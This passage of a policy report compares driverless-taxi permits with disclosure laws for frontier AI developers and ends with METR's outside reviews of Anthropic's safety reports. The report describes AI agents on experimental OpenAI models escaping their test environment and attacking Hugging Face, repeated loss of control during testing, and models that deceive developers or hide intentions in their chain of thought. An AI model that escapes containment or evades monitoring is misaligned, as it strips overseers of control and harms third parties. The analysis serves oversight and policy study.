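Cruise received California's first driverless pilot permit in June 2021 and its first driverless deployment permit a year later, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge fares across San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected, partly because the cars kept getting in the way of fire engines.

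On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over, as it was built to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned that it had moved again. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to rely on the video to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. The staff already knew about the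 dragging but did not mention it, and Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted it.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, which the DMV's order does not name, and not through crash reporting. It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

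The written report mattered later because the authorities could prove it was incomplete. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The CPUC had already approved a $112,500 penalty in June because the company had not given it a full account.

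Those penalties total about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It never ran driverless taxis in California again, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the service. General Motors cited growing competition and the expense of expanding, so the suspension wasn't the only cause, but it had left Cruise a year behind Waymo. This fits the prediction that disclosure changes conduct mainly when someone has the power to act on the information.

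The 2026 rules might not reveal a similar omission any sooner. A car must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the Cruise taxi dragged the woman after the collision. The DMV can demand footage of what happened afterward, as it did in 2023, but only if it knows there is something to ask for.

### Suspending a permit, or part of one

The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit on 30 days' notice if, for example, the company lets its insurance lapse, submits misleading information or ignores a request for information. It can act immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information or if the cars pose an imminent hazard. It can also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. The company can get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but the suspension stays in force until then.

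The department also has milder options. It can shrink the fleet, restrict its hours or the types of road it uses, or require a human in the car again. These options make the threat of action more credible, since a regulator may hesitate to shut down a whole service over one fault.

The DMV used one of them against Waymo in November 2026. The trouble had begun that spring. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way, according to the company's account in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that Waymo restricted freeway driving, then recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software fix after 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area.

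The cars later returned to the freeways. On 11 November the DMV barred them from California's freeways, saying they had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that another car had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic. The restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

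Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California order therefore changed the company's service in three other states.

The May incidents caused no reported injuries. A car that drives into a work zone and hits nothing does not appear in the crash figures, even if it came within a few feet of a road worker. If a regulator counts only crashes, avoiding such near misses is a form of noncontractible quality. The DMV could still act, because its test is whether the cars pose a hazard. Police notices should help it spot such hazards earlier.

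### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Compulsory crash reports have made it possible to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The most detailed comparison, published by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

Kusano's team compared Waymo's crashes per mile, using its reports to NHTSA, with those of human drivers, using police records. Waymo drives mostly in busy districts, so the team gave more weight to human crashes in those places. It also adjusted for injuries that people never report to the police. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers, 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian and 82 per cent fewer that injured a cyclist. The American Bazaar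 reported that by June 2026 Waymo was claiming more than 170 million miles and a thirteenfold reduction, or about 92 per cent, in crashes with serious injuries.

All of Kusano's co-authors worked for Waymo, which is a reason for caution. But outsiders can check the crashes against the federal records, which makes the study more credible than a company's figures usually are. The mileage is harder to verify nationally, because NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. In California, the CPUC publishes quarterly data on driverless mileage, and the DMV now also collects mileage from companies with deployment permits. The federal records need careful handling too, because NHTSA warns that several companies may have reported the same crash with different details.

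Insurance claims provide a second check. In 2024 Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers. They found that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. The human average includes old cars without modern safety equipment, but the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when the team compared Waymo only with people driving recent models.

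Researchers with no tie to the industry have also used the reports. In a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles. Automated vehicles did better in most situations but appeared to do worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. The study sampled crashes rather than miles driven, so it is better for identifying the situations in which automated vehicles have trouble than for measuring how safe they are overall.

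Deaths are too rare for any of these studies to settle. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND explained why in 2016. Suppose that human drivers cause λ deaths per mile. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be:

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

A death-free record shows with 95 per cent confidence that the car is safer than human drivers only if a car with the human death rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of matching it. This takes about 3/λ miles, where λ is the human death rate per mile. Americans were then suffering 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, and more if any occurred. Waymo's 170 million miles fall well short of that. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is already strong.

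The study of 56.7 million miles also left out freeways. Its results are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but the DMV could not have used those results to predict whether the cars would stay out of a closed freeway lane.

### Who may make the rules

California's 2026 rules were still in force in November 2026, when the DMV used its permit powers against Waymo. The parts on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of a closed area within two minutes.

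Federal law could displace some of California's rules. A state may not set its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers, although it may license vehicles and regulate how people use the roads. This division is hard to apply to driverless cars, because the software is both part of the vehicle and its driver. Covington thinks two of California's design requirements may be vulnerable: a device that lets emergency crews talk to the company, and an indicator that shows when the car is driving itself.

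Covington also reports that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules, and that the Teamsters union in California has vowed to sue. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the design and performance of automated vehicles, but the Senate did not pass it.

The federal crash-reporting order runs for three years from April 2025, so it will lapse in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. If Congress replaced state permits but kept the crash reports, regulators would still learn about many failures, but they would lose the power that let the DMV take Cruise's cars off the road within two weeks of receiving the full video.

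### Why a taxi is easier to license than a general-purpose model

The DMV can limit driverless taxis by place. It can approve Los Angeles before San Diego, and when the cars proved unreliable on freeways, it could bar them from freeways without stopping the rest of the service. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable boundaries, because the same model may draft a contract for one customer and search for software flaws for another, and customers keep finding uses that nobody tested. A licence could exclude certain uses, but enforcing that would require monitoring what customers ask for.

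The harm from driverless taxis is also fairly easy to count. A crash happens at a particular time and place, often in front of witnesses, and the number of crashes can be compared with the number of miles driven. Frontier developers now have to report some serious incidents too, but a victim of fraud may never learn that a model wrote the message. There is also no good equivalent of the mile for AI models, because a billion harmless conversations reveal little about the danger of one in which somebody gets help with a weapon.

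Finally, a regulator can compare driverless taxis with human drivers, because society has long experience of how often human drivers hurt people. A similar comparison works for some uses of a general-purpose model, such as medical advice, but not for abilities that no person has, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws at once. Even for taxis, it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to collect the evidence on deaths. A regulator can't wait for a comparable record of catastrophes before deciding whether a model is safe to release.

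## Disclosure laws for frontier AI developers in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union rely mainly on disclosure to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer must explain how it manages severe risks and report some of its failures. It does not need a permit comparable to the one California requires of driverless taxi operators, which allows the state to order their taxis off its freeways.

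Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the state lets developers design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Public bodies can then check the developers' claims. This approach responds to the problem that rules written too early may entrench the wrong precautions, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed.

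### What a developer must publish in California

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

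The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Most frauds and accidents are too small to meet this threshold. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

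SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards applied at those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, so a developer could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by saying that it seldom uses them. But the developer must follow the framework it publishes, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

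The second public document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

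Developers may redact either document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, which gives a later investigator something to compare with the public text.

### What only the state receives

Developers report the most serious failures privately. A frontier developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers four situations:

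- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

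Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains how to submit both kinds of report confidentially. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports, so outsiders cannot request copies. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report containing only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

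Employees can also disclose risks. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer in another department who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations but was not designed for AI risks.

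Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, or not following its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have some of the same duties.

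### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which she signed into law as an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment copies much of California's SB 53, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

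The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), the amendment as its sponsor introduced it, differs from SB 53 in several ways. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, words that SB 53 lacks. A second or later violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and it can write further rules and charge large developers for its running costs.

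A large developer will also need to file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The amendment gives the office no power to refuse the statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement only partly resembles a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

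After the negotiations, the final act also lacked the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Illinois has since added an audit requirement to a similar law.

### The European Union sends more to a regulator

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the European Commission in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

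Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each model, normally before it goes on sale. The report must explain how the company identified and analysed the risks, why it considers them acceptable, and what outside evaluators found. Signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office therefore receives far more information than the regulator in California, although the public may receive less than it does there.

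| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Report on a new model | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
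| Whistleblowers | Staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | No protection in the act itself | General EU whistleblower directive |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million under the AI Act, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California.

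### How frameworks have changed

By the end of SB 53's first year, many safety frameworks were public. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve from the twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. He traced 710 commitments across successive versions to check whether the company's own account of each revision disclosed each important change.

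Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and these eight contained 392 material changes, such as a new threshold or a "must" that became a "may". For 64 per cent of the changes, the account did not identify the change and its direction. It often included a general hint, for example that safeguards had become less prescriptive, but for 30 per cent of the changes there was not even a hint.

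Google DeepMind's safety framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research "substantially", and gave doubling the pace as an example. A later version dropped the example, while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI's framework once promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a clause that left outside evaluations to the company's discretion, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not include this one.

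Of the material changes through which Zhu could trace an existing commitment, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated it. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so weakenings made up slightly less than half of all material changes. Companies left 70 per cent of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

Zhu used AI models for much of the coding and settled disputed cases himself. No other person coded the changes independently. Distinguishing a clear announcement from a hint also takes some judgement. The finding that companies leave many changes out seems solid, but the exact percentage is less certain.

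SB 53's duty to justify changes has not obviously helped. The share of unidentified changes was 60 per cent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it, but these are too few revisions to show that the law made any difference. Zhu proposes a modest remedy, which is to require developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would nearly meet this requirement, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its main safety policy, though not for the largest.

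### What readers find missing

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks quantified how much risk the company would tolerate or stated which capabilities would make it pause development. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

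*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on a wider range of disclosures, using 100 yes-or-no indicators such as whether a company explains where its training data came from. It used information that companies supplied or had already made public. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may reflect a harder test because the team had also revised the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

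The scores date from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they give a baseline for judging the law. They do not directly measure safety. IBM's high score shows that it explains a great deal about its models, which could be dangerous or harmless.

### The first complaints, and an incident nobody had to report

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It argued that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company had promised in its framework for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

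In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments that it had committed to publish for its Astra models, including one on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. It is easier to prove that a developer did not publish a document than that it broke a promise about safeguards, because anyone can look for the document and there is no need to establish what the developer meant.

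The biggest test of these laws came in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

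The definition of a critical safety incident explains how this could happen. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category, deception of the developer, could apply. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill at the time, and it is debatable whether that test was "designed to elicit" deception and whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) called it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a reporting duty under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

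The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even those that cause no deaths and less than a billion dollars of damage. It would fit the attack better, although it is less certain how it applies to an experimental model that has never been on the market.

Driverless taxi companies must report even minor collisions with cyclists, but under SB 53, AI developers mostly have to report only after someone has died or been injured. The law therefore yields little information about near misses. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has asked the state to strengthen it.

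In November 2026 the California attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws in its caption, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. Because SB 53 reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had reported any of them to the state.

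### New York City's missing hiring audits

SB 53 is too new to show how well companies comply with disclosure laws over several years, but New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, offers some evidence. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias each year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that they use the tools.

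For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports for 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent of the total, and 13 notices.

The researchers could not establish whether employers had ignored the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and under the city's rules an employer can decide that its tool falls outside this definition because a manager also weighs other factors. An employer with no posted audit might be breaking the law, might have concluded that the law does not apply, or might not use such a tool at all. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

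Nearly all the audits that did appear reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law had never covered it.

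*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller, found that New York City was doing little to check whether companies complied with its law on automated employment decision tools. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

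Frontier developers have less room to escape their law altogether, because there are only a few of them and they would find it hard to hide that they have trained a very large model or earned $500 million. But SB 53 lets them decide first whether a change is "material", an incident is "critical" or a redaction is "necessary". A regulator that waits for complaints will rarely hear about these decisions, because the public cannot see them.

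### Does publication discipline developers?

Supporters of disclosure reasonably argue that written commitments give employees, journalists and customers something to hold a company to. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability, and as a source of information for later policy. Zhu's measurements and the accusations against OpenAI were possible only because developers had published documents that outsiders could examine.

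Critics mainly object that developers write the standard and then report on how well they have met it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that SB 53 essentially asks a company to choose its own safety plan, describe it honestly and not violate it, but lets the company change the plan. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Some developers let evaluators such as METR check their risk reports, but SB 53 does not require this.

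Making the framework binding may encourage vagueness. Suppose one developer promises to have an outside team test every new model for at least 30 days, and another promises "appropriate external input". The attorney general could easily prove in court that the first developer broke its promise, but not the second, so a cautious lawyer would prefer the second wording. DeepMind dropped its numerical example before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not cause that change, but SB 53 gives other developers a reason to do the same.

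According to the economic analysis set out earlier, disclosure will change conduct mainly when someone can act on it, and the first year's evidence is broadly consistent with that prediction. Publication alone has not made developers candid about weakening their commitments. A $1 million fine is also small beside the cost of delaying a major release. The attorney general's lawsuit may matter more, because it uses OpenAI's public assurances as evidence that the company misled people. If it succeeds, developers will have a stronger reason to check that what they publish is true, though perhaps also to publish fewer assurances.

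Although *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a critical first step, it argues that California should strengthen outside assessment and make sure that the government hears about serious incidents. One author now works for the state's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, so they know the field from the inside, which has advantages and drawbacks.

### Can American governments compel these disclosures?

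American courts might strike down a stricter disclosure law. The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, which can include trade secrets.

The most favourable precedent for disclosure laws is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer in Ohio had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that such advertisements mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government can generally compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a commercial service if the requirement is reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since applied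 this lenient test to health and safety information as well as to misleading advertisements.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit declined to apply the test to a California law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these reports went beyond commercial facts because they forced companies to take positions on controversial questions. It instead applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and found that the reporting provisions probably failed. California later agreed not to enforce them.

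Parts of SB 53 look safe under *Zauderer* because they require developers to disclose facts, such as a model's release date and whether an outside evaluator tested it. A developer could object that an assessment of catastrophic risk is a contested opinion about the future, and that a safety framework is not advertising. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit objected to a law that made online businesses report on the risk of exposing children to harmful material. The state would reply that SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer can comply without judging anyone's speech. The state's argument seems stronger, but a risk assessment is less factual than the warning about court costs that Ohio required in *Zauderer*.

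Disclosure laws can also conflict with trade secret rights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the federal government used and disclosed safety data it had submitted to register its products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets could be property, and held that disclosing them could amount to a taking if the government had promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data. The company had no such claim if it had known that disclosure was possible and had submitted the data anyway in return for permission to sell a pesticide.

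*Monsanto* supports disclosure requirements when a government issues licences, because the applicant can be asked to disclose information in exchange for the licence. What a developer receives in return is less clear under a law like SB 53, which grants no permit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for a farmer's property, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. California would presumably compare frontier models to pesticides, and developers would presumably argue that *Horne* applies instead.

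Courts can protect trade secrets even when the products are dangerous. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. The court considered the law an unconstitutional taking of the companies' trade secrets, despite the state's interest in public health.

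In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that its datasets are valuable because competitors do not know what is in them, and that the law compels speech. The district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that the case could still weaken transparency laws across the United States.

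The constitutional argument based on trade secrets is weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013, because SB 53 lets developers redact their secrets and AB 2013 has no comparable exception. But those redactions also make it harder for outsiders to judge a developer's precautions. Congress could also override state laws like these, even if the courts uphold them.

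## METR's reviews of Anthropic: outside review with negotiated access

SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions, but it doesn't provide for anyone to check that the descriptions are accurate. Some developers voluntarily invite outside reviewers. Anthropic has done so repeatedly since 2025 with METR, a non-profit research group, and the two have published enough about the arrangement to show what a voluntary review can achieve. METR has found errors in Anthropic's safety reports, and it has seen far more information than Anthropic has let it publish.

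### A reviewer with no legal powers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR measures how much agents can do alone and, more recently, has studied whether they might do things nobody intended.

Donations pay for most of this work, and a contract with the EU's AI Office brings in a little more. Donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work for frontier developers, but it does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units companies use to meter their models.

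Anthropic therefore can't withhold a fee if it dislikes a review, but it could withhold access, which METR needs for both its reviews and its research. METR has no legal power to enter a company or demand a document, so a review happens only if the company agrees to it and to its terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company agrees to outside review. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some relevant information would help malicious users or competitors. An evaluator can examine that information privately and publish a reasoned conclusion. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

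### October 2025: a pilot on sabotage

The first review concerned the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had written a report arguing that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic let METR see the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from safety tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold.

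METR also drew up an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions its judgement would rest on, such as that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal an ability and knew of no reason why the test results would be misleading. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether they would give the same ones. It managed only one interview before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

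METR's questions led Anthropic to reconsider an answer about the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Researchers read this text for signs of bad intentions, but a model that has been penalised for what it writes there may learn to make the text look more innocent. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. A reader of the public report alone could not have caught the problem with this claim, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

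METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, though it thought Anthropic too confident that its tests would reveal a model with bad intentions. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had changed its report in the meantime.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. The redactions covered technical matters such as how the company trains its models and filters the data, and METR judged them reasonable, with one objection. Anthropic had removed the information it used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between models, and METR recommended that the public version at least summarise it. Anthropic then added some details. The checklist questions are public, but METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

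METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work against a developer that set out to game the review. Such a developer could have prepared its witnesses or withheld a document.

METR's next review, in March (METR 2026), followed much the same pattern. It covered sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again saw the unredacted report.

### May 2026: a conclusion without enough evidence

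METR was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The danger is that a model able to do scientists' work could greatly speed up progress in AI or in a field such as biological weapons. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe in this way was very low.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey.

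The most serious problem was the choice of answers. The lowest probability an employee could select was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50 per cent. Sixteen respondents could all choose that answer while believing the chance was 40 per cent, which is not very low.

Five employees had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the others, but it saw only summaries of the conversations, and people may be more willing to give a reassuring answer to a colleague than on a form. Anthropic also stated at the top of the survey that it would use the results to help rule a danger level in or out.

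METR doubted that employees could judge the matter well even with a better questionnaire. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The argument also had a gap, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, and progress might speed up dramatically well before that. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, the danger could arise while humans were still nominally in charge.

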